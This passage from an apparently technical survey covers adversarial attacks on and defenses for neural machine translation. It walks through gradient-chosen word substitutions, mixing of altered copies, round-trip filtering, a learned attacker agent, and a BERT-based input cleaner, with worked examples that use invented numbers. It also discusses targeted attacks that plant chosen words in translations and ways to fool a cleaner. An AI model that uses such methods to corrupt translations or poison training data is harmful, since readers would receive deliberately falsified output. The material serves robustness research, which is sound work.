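*HotFlip* ranks candidates by the product (v′ − v) · g, the estimated change in the loss. AdvGen ranks them by the cosine, which divides that product by the lengths of the two vectors. Since g is the same for every candidate at a position, this in effect ranks candidates by the estimated rise in loss per unit of distance. AdvGen can therefore rank a short step closely aligned with g above a longer step with a larger estimated effect. Like the one-shot character attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, it changes all the chosen positions at once without accounting for how the changes interact.

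The algorithm then runs a second time, on the decoder input z. In ordinary training, z is a start marker followed by the words of the reference translation. One difference from the first run is that the loss, −log P(y | x′), is computed with the altered source x′.

Its positions depend on the model's attention scores. If M(i, j) is the score between source word i and target word j, the chance of drawing position j is

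P(j) = Σᵢ M(i, j) / Σₖ Σᵢ M(i, k)

where i runs only over the source words that AdvGen has replaced. Target words linked to a replaced source word are thus the most likely to change.

The candidates for each position come from an average of two predictions, one from a language model for the target language and one from the translation model after it reads x′ and the preceding reference words. The list therefore tends to include words that the translation model might wrongly produce for the altered sentence.

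The result is an altered decoder input z′. The robustness loss is −log P(y | x′, z′), where y is still the original reference. The model reads an altered source and a partly wrong translation so far, and has to predict the correct next word. The full training objective has four parts:

L = L_clean + L_robust + L_lm(source) + L_lm(target)

The last two are the losses of the language models, which keep learning during training and share word embeddings with the translation model. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey call the change to the source an attack and the change to the decoder input a defense, although they use the same procedure to raise the loss in both cases.

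### One sentence through the algorithm

This example uses the French sentence *Paul aime ce film*, with the reference translation "Paul likes this film". All the numbers are invented, and the embeddings have only two coordinates.

A quarter of four words is one, so AdvGen draws one word. Suppose it is *aime* (likes), with embedding (1, 1) and gradient (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Three of the language model's candidates compare as follows.

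| Candidate | Embedding | Shift from *aime* | Estimated rise in loss | Cosine with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adore* (loves) | (1.4, 1.3) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| *déteste* (hates) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *regarde* (watches) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.20 | 0.60 |

*HotFlip* would pick *regarde*. AdvGen picks *adore*, so x′ is *Paul adore ce film*.

For the decoder input, suppose the attention scores between the replaced word and the four target words are 0.1 for "Paul", 0.9 for "likes", 0.3 for "this" and 0.2 for "film". The scores add up to 1.5, so the probabilities of drawing each position are 0.07, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.13. With a ratio of one half, AdvGen draws two positions, say "likes" and "this". For "likes", the language model assigns "loves" a probability of 0.20, and the translation model, given *adore*, assigns it 0.60. The average of 0.40 easily puts "loves" on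 the list. Suppose the gradient then selects "loves" to replace "likes" and "the" to replace "this".

The model now trains on both versions of the sentence.

| Word to predict | Clean decoder input | Probability | Altered decoder input | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | (start) | 0.9 | (start) | 0.9 |
| likes | Paul | 0.8 | Paul | 0.3 |
| this | Paul likes | 0.9 | Paul loves | 0.7 |
| film | Paul likes this | 0.8 | Paul loves the | 0.5 |

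The clean loss is 0.66 and the robustness loss is 2.36. About half of the robustness loss comes from "likes", which the model gives a low probability because "loves" is a better translation of *adore*. The last two rows train the decoder to continue correctly after a wrong word.

### Candidates that fit the sentence but change its meaning

*Déteste* ranked second in the example. If it had ranked first, the translation model would have trained on a French sentence meaning "Paul hates this film" paired with "Paul likes this film". Cheng, Jiang and Macherey say the language model helps keep replacements close in meaning to the original words, but it predicts each word only from the surrounding words, and a word and its opposite often fit the same context.

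Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) give a real case in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*. They took only the top candidate from a similar language model, and the model replaced "support" with "oppose" in a Chinese sentence about resolutely supporting the government's measures. They changed the English reference to match, but AdvGen leaves the reference unchanged. Even the opening example of the 2019 paper has this problem. It presents changing "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence as minor, but a correct English translation would have to change too.

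False pairs like these lowered clean scores in the experiments of Michel and colleagues. They may do the same here when AdvGen replaces more of the source, since the reference is then less likely to remain a correct translation. With the decoder input unaltered, replacing a quarter of the source words gave 45.23 BLEU on clean text, but replacing half gave 44.25, slightly below the 44.59 of ordinary training. *AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same team, called these training sentences "unnatural".

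### Why wrong words in the decoder input might help

Teacher forcing does not train a decoder to continue from its own mistakes. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes this mismatch between training and use, called exposure bias, from error propagation, the build-up of further errors that can result. An altered source sentence makes the problem worse because the decoder is more likely to make an early mistake and then has to continue from a prefix unlike any in its training.

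Altering the decoder input gives the model practice at this. In the example, the decoder has read "Paul loves the" and must still predict "film". Because the previous words may be wrong, the model should learn to rely more on the source sentence, which would make one wrong word less likely to lead to another.

Other work gives this explanation some indirect support. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that exposure bias contributed to hallucinations (translations with little connection to the source) on kinds of text missing from the training data. A training method that avoids exposure bias reduced them. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that dropping random words from the decoder input may be the simplest remedy. AdvGen goes further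 by inserting plausible wrong words.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey measured each part's contribution by training models without it. The scores are for clean Chinese-to-English text.

| Parts of the training loss | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Clean loss only | 44.59 |
| Clean loss and language models | 45.08 |
| The same, with altered source | 45.23 |
| The same, with altered decoder input | 46.26 |
| The same, with both altered | 46.95 |
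| Both altered, without the language-model losses | 46.61 |

According to the paper's text, removing the altered decoder input lowers BLEU by 1.87, but its table shows a drop of 1.72, from 46.95 to 45.23. The 1.87 figure is the difference between 46.95 and 45.08, the score when neither the source nor the decoder input is altered.

By either figure, the decoder input matters most. With language models, altering only the source added 0.15 to the score, altering only the decoder input added 1.18, and altering both added 1.87. The decoder-only model had no replaced source words to guide it, so it altered words at random positions, but it still gained most of the benefit. This fits the idea that exposure bias hurts translation in general, including translation of unaltered text.

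But the ablation used only clean text, so it shows which parts improve ordinary translation, not which ones help when the input has been changed. If wrong words in the decoder input do stop errors from spreading, removing them should reduce translation quality more on altered sentences than on clean ones. The paper does not include this comparison.

### Gains on clean text

The method raised BLEU by an average of 2.25 points across the Chinese-to-English validation set and five test sets, with a largest gain of 2.8. The English-to-German gains were 1.04 for a standard transformer (27.30 to 28.34) and 1.61 for a larger one (28.40 to 30.01). These are large improvements for a method that needs no extra text. On the Chinese-to-English validation set, the method scored 46.95, compared with 46.39 for a model trained with 1.2 million additional English sentences and their machine translations into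 Chinese.

Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021), in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, reimplemented the method at Naver Labs Europe with mixed results. On a small German-to-English collection of about 200,000 sentences, it scored 34.9, compared with 33.5 for the base model and 34.0 for training with random replacements. They could not reproduce the English-to-German results, even after discussing crucial parts of their code with the author. They did not test Chinese to English.

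Reports also differ on how much AdvGen slows training. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey report that it adds at most 20% to training time. In the reimplementation, training took 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary transformer, because each step needs two forward and backward passes through the model as well as two language models of about its size.

Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant point out that adding altered sentences also makes each training batch larger, and a larger batch alone can improve a model. When they doubled the batch size of an ordinary English-to-German model, BLEU rose from 26.1 to 26.7 with one vocabulary and from 26.3 to 26.4 with another. They criticize earlier papers for not comparing adversarial training with either larger batches or random substitution.

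The second complaint is a little harsh, since the 2019 paper did include SwitchOut, a method that replaces random words in both the source and the target. SwitchOut scored 45.47 BLEU on the Chinese validation set. Choosing at random from AdvGen's candidate lists would have been a more informative comparison, because it would have separated the gradient's contribution from the benefit of training on plausible replacements. Without that comparison, the gain of 2.36 BLEU on this set is good evidence that the whole method works but weak evidence that the gradient helps.

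### The noise test

To measure robustness, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey altered the Chinese validation set. They replaced random words, up to a fixed share of each sentence, with words that had similar embeddings. For every sentence they made 100 noisy versions, scored them with a bidirectional language model and kept the one with the best score.

One published example replaces a Chinese word for "close" with a synonym in a sentence about relations between China and Russia. The ordinary transformer's translation no longer names either country and refers only to "the two countries". The defended model's translation keeps both names and only changes "reflects" to "embodied".

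The table shows BLEU against human references at different shares of replaced words. The last column compares each model's output at 15% noise with its own output on clean text. The second row shows a method that shifts embeddings along the gradient without changing any words, and the third shows the lexical version of adversarial stability training, rebuilt on the same transformer.

| Training | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | Fall at 15% | Agreement with own clean output |
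|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 | 8.88 | 52.50 |
| Shifted embeddings | 45.11 | 42.11 | 39.39 | 36.44 | 8.67 | 53.51 |
| Adversarial stability training | 45.78 | 42.90 | 40.58 | 38.46 | 7.32 | 56.11 |
| Doubly adversarial inputs | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 | 7.06 | 60.70 |

At 15% noise, the defended model scores 4.18 points higher than the ordinary one. It already scored 2.36 points higher on clean text, so more than half of its advantage comes from better translation in general. The remaining 1.82 points are robustness in the narrower sense, since noise lowers the ordinary model's score by 8.88 points (20% of its clean score) and the defended model's by 7.06 points (15%).

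Adversarial stability training uses random replacements and no gradients. At 10% noise it lost 5.20 points and the newer method lost 5.24. At 15% noise it lost only 0.26 points more than the newer method. By this measure, choosing the words with the gradient and altering the decoder input improved translation but added almost nothing to the older method's resistance to noise.

Agreement with a model's own output on clean input is a better measure of stability, because a high starting score does not raise it. The newer method scores 60.70 on this measure, against 56.11 for stability training and 52.50 for ordinary training. Even at 60.70, the output still changes a lot when the test replaces about one word in seven.

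Agreement is also a flawed measure because words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning, in which case replacing one with the other should change the translation. A model that ignores the replaced word and guesses from context will then score higher than one that translates it faithfully. Training on false pairs could teach a model to do this, so part of the rise in agreement may come from relying less on individual source words. Human ratings of the noisy translations could have shown whether this happened.

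Random replacement during training also helped in the Naver experiments. In a similar test with a tenth of the words replaced, it raised an ordinary English-to-German model's agreement with its clean output from 46.7 to 49.4, while doubling the batch size lowered agreement to 45.9. Training on replaced words, however they are chosen, thus seems to give some stability that larger batches do not.

### The attacks that the evaluation left out

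The noise was the same for every model. The language-model filter selected the most natural of the 100 versions of each sentence. An attacker would instead have kept the version that the translation model handled worst, which would have turned the test into a simple black-box attack with 100 queries per sentence.

AdvGen is itself an untargeted attack, so Cheng, Jiang and Macherey could also have run a white-box test by applying it to the validation sentences with the finished model's gradients. They report no such test, so all the gradient attacks in the paper took place during training.

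Their method might have looked better on that test. In the character-level experiments, training on gradient-chosen edits had an advantage only when the test edits were also chosen using the gradient. The near tie with adversarial stability training could hide a similar advantage.

None of this contradicts the paper's goals. One of its primary goals was better translation of standard clean text, and it uses "adversarial example" for any altered input, whether the change is a natural error or an attack. It concludes that the model is more robust to input noise and makes no claim about security. The problem arises only if a reader takes its use of "attack" and "defense" as evidence about a real adversary.

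Some later work has tested adversarial training against an actual attack. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) trained a speech translation model on altered text and tested it against Morpheus, an attack that lowers translation quality. The training raised the model's average score under attack by more than 3 BLEU. In a separate experiment, a pretrained text translation model still lost an average of 5.2 points to the attack after being fine-tuned for the task. These tests are also untargeted.

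A test with a chosen output would need a different objective. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) searched for small changes to a sentence that would place a preset keyword in its translation, and succeeded for more than 75% of sentences. That rate may be an overestimate, because Wu and colleagues have criticized how researchers usually count such successes. But running the same search on models with and without doubly adversarial training would at least show whether the training lowers the rate.

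It is hard to predict whether training a decoder to recover from wrong words would make targeted attacks harder or easier. It should make it harder to force a whole chosen sentence, because that attack needs the decoder to keep following the wrong words it has already written instead of returning to the source. But it may help an attacker who wants only one chosen word, since a mistranslation such as "arrests" for "helps" is most convincing when every other word is right. The success test of Ebrahimi and colleagues also scores the rest of the translation, so under that test a decoder that recovers well after "arrests" could raise the attack success rate along with the BLEU score.

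## Adversarial data augmentation for translation models

AdvGen makes one altered copy of each sentence pair, which covers few of the edits an attacker could make. In *AdvAug*, Cheng and colleagues tried to cover more by training on the average of two altered copies' embeddings. Three other groups used only real words but chose them in new ways. All four methods raised scores on altered input, but none of the evaluations included an attack designed to produce a specific output.

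### Mixing altered copies of one sentence

AdvAug starts from a training pair (x, y) with decoder input z. AdvGen picks its positions at random, so two runs usually give two different copies, (x′, z′) and (x″, z″). AdvAug draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and averages the copies position by position:

e(x̃ᵢ) = λ e(x′ᵢ) + (1 − λ) e(x″ᵢ)

It mixes the two decoder inputs in the same way, with the same λ. Write m_λ(a, b) for the mix of two whole sentences, and A(x, y) for the set of copies that AdvGen can make from one pair. The distribution of training examples is then

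P_adv = average over training pairs (x, y), over two copies from A(x, y), and over λ, of δ[ m_λ(x′, x″), m_λ(z′, z″) ]

where δ puts all the probability on a single point.

*Paul aime ce film* serves as the example again, with invented embeddings and λ set to 0.6. In one copy, *adore* (loves) replaces *aime* (likes), and in the other, *le* (the) replaces *ce* (this).

| Position | First copy | Second copy | Mixed embedding |
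|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *adore* (1.4, 1.3) | *aime* (1, 1) | (1.24, 1.18) |
| 3 | *ce* (0, 2) | *le* (0.5, 2.4) | (0.2, 2.16) |

*Paul* and *film* stay as they were, because both copies contain them.

The model has to translate the mix as it would the original sentence. Its target is its own current prediction for the clean pair, rather than the reference word alone. If the model gives "likes" a probability of 0.8 and "loves" 0.2 after reading the clean sentence, it should give the same probabilities after reading the mix. Cheng and colleagues found that this worked better than training on the reference directly. As training goes on, the loss counts fewer and fewer mixes, keeping those on which the model does worst.

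All of this assumes that every copy still has the original translation, so any false pairs from AdvGen carry over into the mixes.

### Mixing different sentences

AdvAug's other distribution adapts mixup, a method from image recognition that averages two training images and their labels. It takes two unrelated sentence pairs, pads the shorter one, and mixes their sources, decoder inputs and targets. With ω for the sequence of target probabilities and a subscript 2 for the other pair,

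P_aut = average over two training pairs and over λ, of δ[ m_λ(x, x₂), m_λ(z, z₂), λω + (1 − λ)ω₂ ]

In an example with no attack, one translation starts with "Paul" and the other with "It". If the model assigns each word a probability of 1 in its own translation, a λ of 0.6 gives a target of 0.6 for "Paul" and 0.4 for "It" at the first position.

The loss L_aut is the ordinary loss on clean pairs plus the loss on these mixes. The full method minimizes L_aut + L_adv, where L_adv is the loss on the mixed altered copies.

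### What each part adds on clean text

The table gives Chinese-to-English BLEU on the validation set and, averaged here, on the five test sets.

| Training | Validation | Test average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss only | 44.57 | 43.26 |
| Mixup loss only | 45.12 | 43.96 |
| L_aut (clean and mixup) | 46.73 | 44.91 |
| Doubly adversarial inputs (2019) | 46.95 | 44.98 |
| Clean loss and L_adv | 47.89 | 46.73 |
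| L_aut and L_adv (full AdvAug) | 49.26 | 47.07 |

Mixing altered copies gives the largest gain. Adding L_adv to the clean loss raises test-set scores by 3.5 points, while adding mixup raises them by 1.7. With L_adv already included, mixup adds 1.4 points on the validation set but only 0.3 on the test sets, and it lowers the score on one of the five. The test-set gain is the more reliable estimate because the validation set was also used to tune the method.

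The averaging seems to account for much of the improvement over the 2019 method. When Cheng and colleagues trained on two altered copies without mixing them, they saw no further gain over that method. Mixing the copies more evenly also helped. They draw λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which favors values near 0 and 1 when α is small and values near one half when α is large. With α at 0.2, about two thirds of the draws give one copy more than 90% of the weight, and training with the clean loss and L_adv scored 47.06 on the validation set, almost the same as the older method. With α at 8, the score was 47.89.

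Full AdvAug also raised English-to-French BLEU from 37.57 to 40.91 and English-to-German from 27.30 to 29.57. On the Chinese validation set, it beat the ordinary model trained with extra English sentences and their machine translations. But training took 3.3 times as long as usual. Peters and Martins point out that this kind of special training takes more computation as models grow.

### AdvAug on noisy text

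The noise test, taken from the 2019 paper, replaces random words with similar ones. In one example, it replaces one Chinese word for "but" with another. The ordinary transformer's translation then omits "however" and presents the agreement itself as the cause of the setbacks in a peace process, while AdvAug's translation doesn't change.

| Training | Clean BLEU | Fall at 5% noise | Fall at 10% | Fall at 15% | BLEU at 15% |
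|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 3.05 | 5.75 | 8.88 | 35.71 |
| Source and target embeddings shifted along the gradient | 45.75 | 1.71 | 4.50 | 6.97 | 38.78 |
| Doubly adversarial inputs | 46.95 | 2.75 | 5.24 | 7.06 | 39.89 |
| AdvAug | 49.26 | 1.73 | 4.55 | 7.50 | 41.76 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AdvAug is the most robust model because it has the highest score at every noise level, but most of its lead over the ordinary model comes from better translation of clean text. It leads by 4.67 points on clean text and by 6.05 points at 15% noise. Its score drops less than its predecessor's at 5% and 10% noise but more at 15%. An older and simpler method, which shifts embeddings along the gradient, resists the noise about equally well.

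### Points between words

The mixed embedding (1.24, 1.18) lies between those of *aime* and *adore* and belongs to no French word, so nobody could produce it by typing a sentence. With α at 8, about 97% of the draws give each copy between 25% and 75% of the weight, so AdvAug almost never trains on an altered sentence exactly as AdvGen generated it.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, faced the same problem when they shifted a classifier's word embeddings along the gradient. A shifted embedding corresponds to no word, and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they offered the method only as a way to stabilize the classifier and no longer as a defense. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the shifts to directions that lead toward existing words,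 partly because turning a shifted embedding back into text is hard, but a shift can still stop short of the word. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) also notes that shifted points typically match no word in the dictionary.

A low loss on mixed sentences doesn't guarantee a low loss on any sentence that an attacker can type, because the loss can be small halfway between two sentences and large on either of them. The training may still help on the original sentences, since a model that changes smoothly between two points will often treat the points themselves alike, and AdvAug's scores on noise made of real words suggest that it helps to some extent. But an attacker looks for sentences where it doesn't help, and isn't limited to words from AdvGen's candidate lists. A misspelling may have an embedding far from anything that AdvAug mixed.

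Experiments on images give another reason for caution. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) trained image classifiers on mixes of their internal states. This helped against attacks that take one step along the gradient but made no significant difference against stronger attacks that take many steps. The paper's explanation is that mixing covers only the directions from one example to another, while an attacker can move in any direction. The comparison is loose because an attacker on text has fewer directions available. Still, AdvAug has not been tested against either kind of attack.

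### Doubly-trained augmentation

Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, also moved embeddings, but turned the result back into words. They used two models, one translating from the source language (the forward model) and one translating into it (the backward model). The models share a single table of embeddings for source words. With everything else frozen, training changes that table to minimize

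L = −λ L_forward + (1 − λ) L_backward

where λ, here a fixed weight, was 0.8. A lower L means a higher loss for the forward model and a low one for the backward model. The backward model must still be able to write the correct source words, which is supposed to keep the embeddings close to their old meanings. In a Chinese–English trial, 15 passes over the data cut the forward model's BLEU from 22.8 to 10.9, and the backward model's only from 36.0 to 32.4.

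The next step alters the sentences. Each word piece has a 24% chance of replacement and a 6% chance of deletion. The replacement for s is the piece v, other than s, whose old embedding E(v) points most nearly in the direction of the new embedding E′(s):

s′ = the v with the largest cos( E′(s), E(v) )

An attacker could type the resulting text. But the rule ignores the rest of the sentence, so it always replaces a given piece the same way. The backward model's BLEU score is also weak evidence that the replacements preserve meaning, and Tan and colleagues did not ask human readers to check.

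Finally, they fine-tuned the forward model on the altered sentences and tested it on random deletions and on replacements by the nearest word piece in the original embeddings. They fine-tuned one control model on clean text. They trained another, called simple replacement, in the same way as the full method but kept its embeddings fixed. The table shows the percentage of its clean BLEU that each model lost with 30% noise.

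| Translation into English from | Noise | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Simple replacement | Doubly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Deletion | 63 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Chinese | Replacement | 25 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| German | Deletion | 74 | 73 | 72 | 69 |
| German | Replacement | 44 | 44 | 40 | 37 |
| French | Deletion | 74 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| French | Replacement | 50 | 49 | 46 | 45 |

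The attack step gains one to three points over simple replacement. This small gain is fairly convincing because simple replacement trains on exactly the substitutions used in the test and should have the advantage there. The full method was not always more robust on COMET, although Tan and colleagues say that their models are more robust regardless of noise, metric or language. With 10% of German word pieces replaced, COMET scores fell by 68% for simple replacement and by 69 to 71% for the three versions of the full method.

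### Doubly round-trip translation

AdvGen can pair an altered source sentence with a reference translation that no longer matches it. Lai and colleagues avoided this by changing the reference to match the altered source. This makes it harder to tell whether an altered sentence is really adversarial, because the original reference can no longer be used to judge its translation.

One solution is to translate the sentence into the target language and back, and to compare the result with the start. Let f be the model under attack, g a helper model for the opposite direction, and sim the BLEU score between two sentences. For an altered source x′, the damage is

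d_src = [ sim(x, g(f(x))) − sim(x′, g(f(x′))) ] / sim(x, g(f(x)))

A large d_src may be the helper's fault. In one example, a change from "huge" to "light" left the forward translation quite good, but the helper translated it back badly. Lai and colleagues therefore added a second round trip, which starts from the translation y′ = f(x′):

d_tgt = [ sim(y, f(g(y))) − sim(y′, f(g(y′))) ] / sim(y, f(g(y)))

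They kept x′ only if d_src was above a threshold β and d_tgt was below a threshold γ. Suppose the source trip scores 50 for the original sentence and 20 for the altered one, so d_src is 0.6. If the target trip scores 50 for the reference and 45 for y′, d_tgt is 0.1, and the error is attributed to f. If the target trip scores 15 for y′ instead, d_tgt is 0.7, and the example is rejected when γ is 0.5.

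The search replaces a fifth of the phrases, choosing at each step the phrase whose replacement most degrades the round-trip translation of the source sentence. One language model generates the new source phrase, and another, which takes text in both languages as input, rewrites the matching phrase in the reference translation. The method needs the translation model's outputs but not its gradients.

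For Chinese to English, β was only 0.01, so an altered sentence passed if its round-trip score fell by at least 1%. Nearly 99% of the altered sentences passed, and the target trip then removed 23% of them. Many of the remaining "authentic" adversarial examples may therefore have done very little damage.

The test noise consisted of randomly deleted, swapped, repeated or replaced words, at rates of 10 to 30%. The Chinese-to-English BLEU scores below are averages over those rates. The random-phrase model also trained on matching replacements in both languages, but these were chosen at random rather than for the damage they do.

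| Test text | Ordinary | Random phrases | One round trip | Two round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.72 | 43.12 | 43.06 | 43.48 |
| Deleted words | 26.70 | 27.87 | 27.33 | 28.43 |
| Swapped words | 33.08 | 34.43 | 34.30 | 34.82 |
| Repeated words | 39.16 | 40.33 | 40.82 | 41.07 |
| Replaced source words | 29.86 | 30.62 | 30.55 | 30.56 |
| Words replaced in source and reference | 19.03 | 19.94 | 19.75 | 20.32 |

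Using random phrases gives most of the gain. For English to German, the full method's average changes over the ordinary model were even smaller, from −0.14 to +0.73. The full method helped more on real English text with typos and grammatical errors, raising BLEU for translation into French from 35.02 to 36.36.

Lai and colleagues also measured how much their adversarial examples reduced a model's performance, but they tested only a model that had not trained on them. They did not rerun the search against the defended model.

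### Random replacement without an attack

The results for random phrases and simple replacement raise the question of whether an attack is worth the extra computation during training. In *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, Takase and Kiyono (2021) compared gradient-based shifts of the embeddings with random changes to the words, which require less computation. For a large English-to-German transformer, the gradient method raised average BLEU from 26.88 to 27.34. Replacing words with random ones, favoring those with similar embeddings, raised it to 27.37, and training ran nearly three times as fast as with the gradient method.

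They then replaced 10% of the source words at test time with words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The ordinary model scored 17.80 and the gradient method 18.08, so the gradient method gave almost no protection against this noise. Similar-word replacement scored 23.13.

The comparison did not include AdvAug, and the *AdvAug* experiments had no baseline with random replacement. Mixing two randomly altered copies would be the natural control. If that worked as well as AdvAug, the averaging would explain the gains and AdvGen's gradients would be unnecessary, at least for noise. The earlier experiments with character edits suggest that gradients could still matter against an attacker who uses them.

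### Training on a learned attacker

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, used reinforcement learning to train a network, called the agent, to attack translation models. The agent goes through the sentence from left to right and decides whether to replace each word with one that has a similar embedding. A discriminator estimates whether the altered source still matches the reference translation. The agent gets a reward at each step while the match holds, a penalty if the discriminator rejects every sentence in the batch, and a final reward for the relative fall in BLEU.

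The resulting errors can be serious. In a Chinese sentence about suspects detained in Yemen, the agent replaced one suffix used for people with another. The model then translated the sentence as saying that the authorities were detaining "the victim".

The agent lowered a Chinese-to-English transformer's BLEU from 44.06 to 35.48. Human raters gave its altered sentences 3.79 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. Zou and colleagues then used the agent to alter all 1.3 million training sentences, paired them with the original translations, and continued training the model on both the old and new pairs. BLEU on the attacked test set rose to 40.31, recovering 56% of the loss, while BLEU on the unaltered test set fell to 43.60.

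This is the only one of the four methods whose defended model was tested against a deliberate attack. But the attacker was the same agent that had supplied the training data, and it had learned to attack the model before the extra training. Zou and colleagues do not report training a new agent against the defended model. They also had an agent trained on an older recurrent network, which lowered the undefended transformer's score to 33.14, further than the agent trained on the transformer itself did. They do not report how the defended model performed against it.

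### Fixed and recomputed attacks

| Method | Alterations in the test | Recomputed against the defended model? | Chosen output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAug | random similar words | no | no |
| Doubly-trained augmentation | random deletions and nearest-word replacements | no | no |
| Doubly round-trip translation | random word changes and natural errors | no | no |
| Learned attacker | edits by the agent used for training | no | no |

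None of these tests used gradients to choose its alterations. Testing a model with an attack that isn't recomputed for it can make the model look far more robust than it is. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a film-review classifier by replacing words with synonyms, which cut its accuracy to 3.5%. They then retrained the classifier with a different random seed and no defense. The retrained classifier got 76.6% of the old attack inputs right, but only 1.6% when they reran the attack against it.

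Part of the recovery after training on the agent's edits could have the same cause, since any further training changes the model. The effect is probably smaller in this case, because the agents' attacks transferred between quite different translation models.

Si and colleagues call their recomputed test "targeted" because the attack is aimed at a particular model, not at a chosen output as in a targeted attack on translation. The test is still the best available evidence for AdvAug's central idea, because they also mixed the representations of adversarial examples. With one pretrained classifier, accuracy under a recomputed attack was 6.4% without a defense, 12.5% after training on adversarial examples, 21.1% after mixing clean examples, and 51.8% after doing both. With another classifier, the combination reached only 4.5% under the same attack.

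Mixing can protect against real, typed attacks, but not reliably. This result is hard to apply to targeted attacks on translation because a film review classifier has only two possible outputs, so an attacker who makes it wrong also determines its answer. A translation can be wrong in many ways, and a defense that prevents most errors may still allow the few that contain the attacker's word.

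## Cleaning noisy inputs and poisoned training data

The defenses so far train a model to cope with altered text. Others clean the text itself. To handle misspelled and altered inputs, a separate model can correct a sentence before translation, or the translation model can learn to restore it while translating. If an attacker has tampered with the training data, a filter can remove suspicious sentence pairs before training. The filter's developers measured how often the attacker's chosen words appeared in translations.

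### Correcting a sentence with a masked language model

*Contextual Text Denoising with Masked Language Models* (Sun and Jiang, 2019) uses BERT, a ready-made bidirectional language model trained to fill in hidden ("masked") words, to clean text before it reaches a translation system. The cleaner goes through each sentence from left to right, one word at a time, skipping numbers and punctuation.

1. Replace the word with one, two, three or four masks. BERT works with pieces of words, and the correct word may have more pieces than the misspelling.
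2. Append the original noisy sentence, because the misspelling itself is a useful clue.
3. Collect BERT's most likely fillings, 3,000 for a single mask and 68 combinations for the longer ones.
4. Choose the candidate with the smallest edit distance from the original word, meaning the fewest letters to insert, delete or replace.

Their example is "there is a fat dack swimming in the leake". Google Translate turned this into a Chinese sentence about a fat person, and a commercial spell-checker changed the English to "a fat sack swimming in the leak". The BERT cleaner restored both "duck" and "lake".

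The table works through "dack", and then through a fluent substitution in which someone has replaced "swimming" with "paddling". The ranks are invented.

| Word in the input | Candidate | BERT's rank | Among the 3,000? | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dack | fish | 2 | yes | 4 |
| dack | duck | 3 | yes | 1 |
| dack | back | 900 | yes | 1 |
| dack | sack | 5,200 | no | 1 |
| paddling | swimming | 1 | yes | 5 |
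| paddling | paddling | 40 | yes | 0 |

BERT's ranking rules out "sack", but "duck" and "back" tie. The published rule does not include a way to break ties. If ties go to the more likely word, the cleaner picks "duck".

The cleaner keeps "paddling" because a word on the list has a distance of zero from itself and is therefore always the closest match. The same applies to any real word that BERT ranks among its 3,000 most likely, about a tenth of its vocabulary. If "paddling" made the translation model write a harmful word, this cleaner would not help. A shorter list would catch more substitutions but would also replace more correct words that are hard to predict. For a different task, Sun and Jiang lengthened the single-mask list to 10,000 because the texts contained many names.

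The tests used English-to-German translation with errors in 20% of the words. The artificial errors were random swaps, deletions, replacements and insertions of letters, and the natural ones came from records of human mistakes. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Input | Google Translate | Transformer trained on TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.49 | 28.06 |
| Artificial errors | 28.11 | 22.27 |
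| Artificial errors, spell-checker | 26.28 | 21.15 |
| Artificial errors, BERT cleaner | 28.96 | 25.80 |
| Natural errors | 25.22 | 17.29 |
| Natural errors, spell-checker | 20.90 | 15.04 |
| Natural errors, BERT cleaner | 25.49 | 21.40 |

For the TED model, the cleaner recovered 61% of the loss from artificial errors and 38% of the loss from natural ones. For Google Translate, it recovered 25% and 4%. The spell-checker made every score worse, probably because a wrong but real word harms a translation more than a misspelling does.

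Peters and Martins also found that correction helps weaker systems most. When at least half of the English words contained errors, a large correction model raised a conventional French translation model's COMET score by more than 40 points but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. On real Reddit posts, which contain few misspellings, correction lowered the score of every system they tested by at least one point.

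None of these experiments included an attacker. Someone who knew how the cleaner worked could look for a misspelling that readers understand but that the cleaner changes to the wrong word, as the spell-checker did with "sack". An attack that used only the translation model's gradients would miss such inputs, because the cleaner picks the word with the smallest edit distance, and that step has no useful gradient. A fair test would have to search for inputs that fool the cleaner and the translation model together.

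The closest evidence comes from text classification. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word-recognition model in front of a sentiment classifier to correct misspellings. One deliberately chosen character edit per text cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and this cleaner raised it back to 75%. They also found that better word recognition did not always make the classifier more robust, so a cleaner's accuracy on random typos does not reliably predict how well it protects against an attacker.

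### A second decoder that writes the clean sentence

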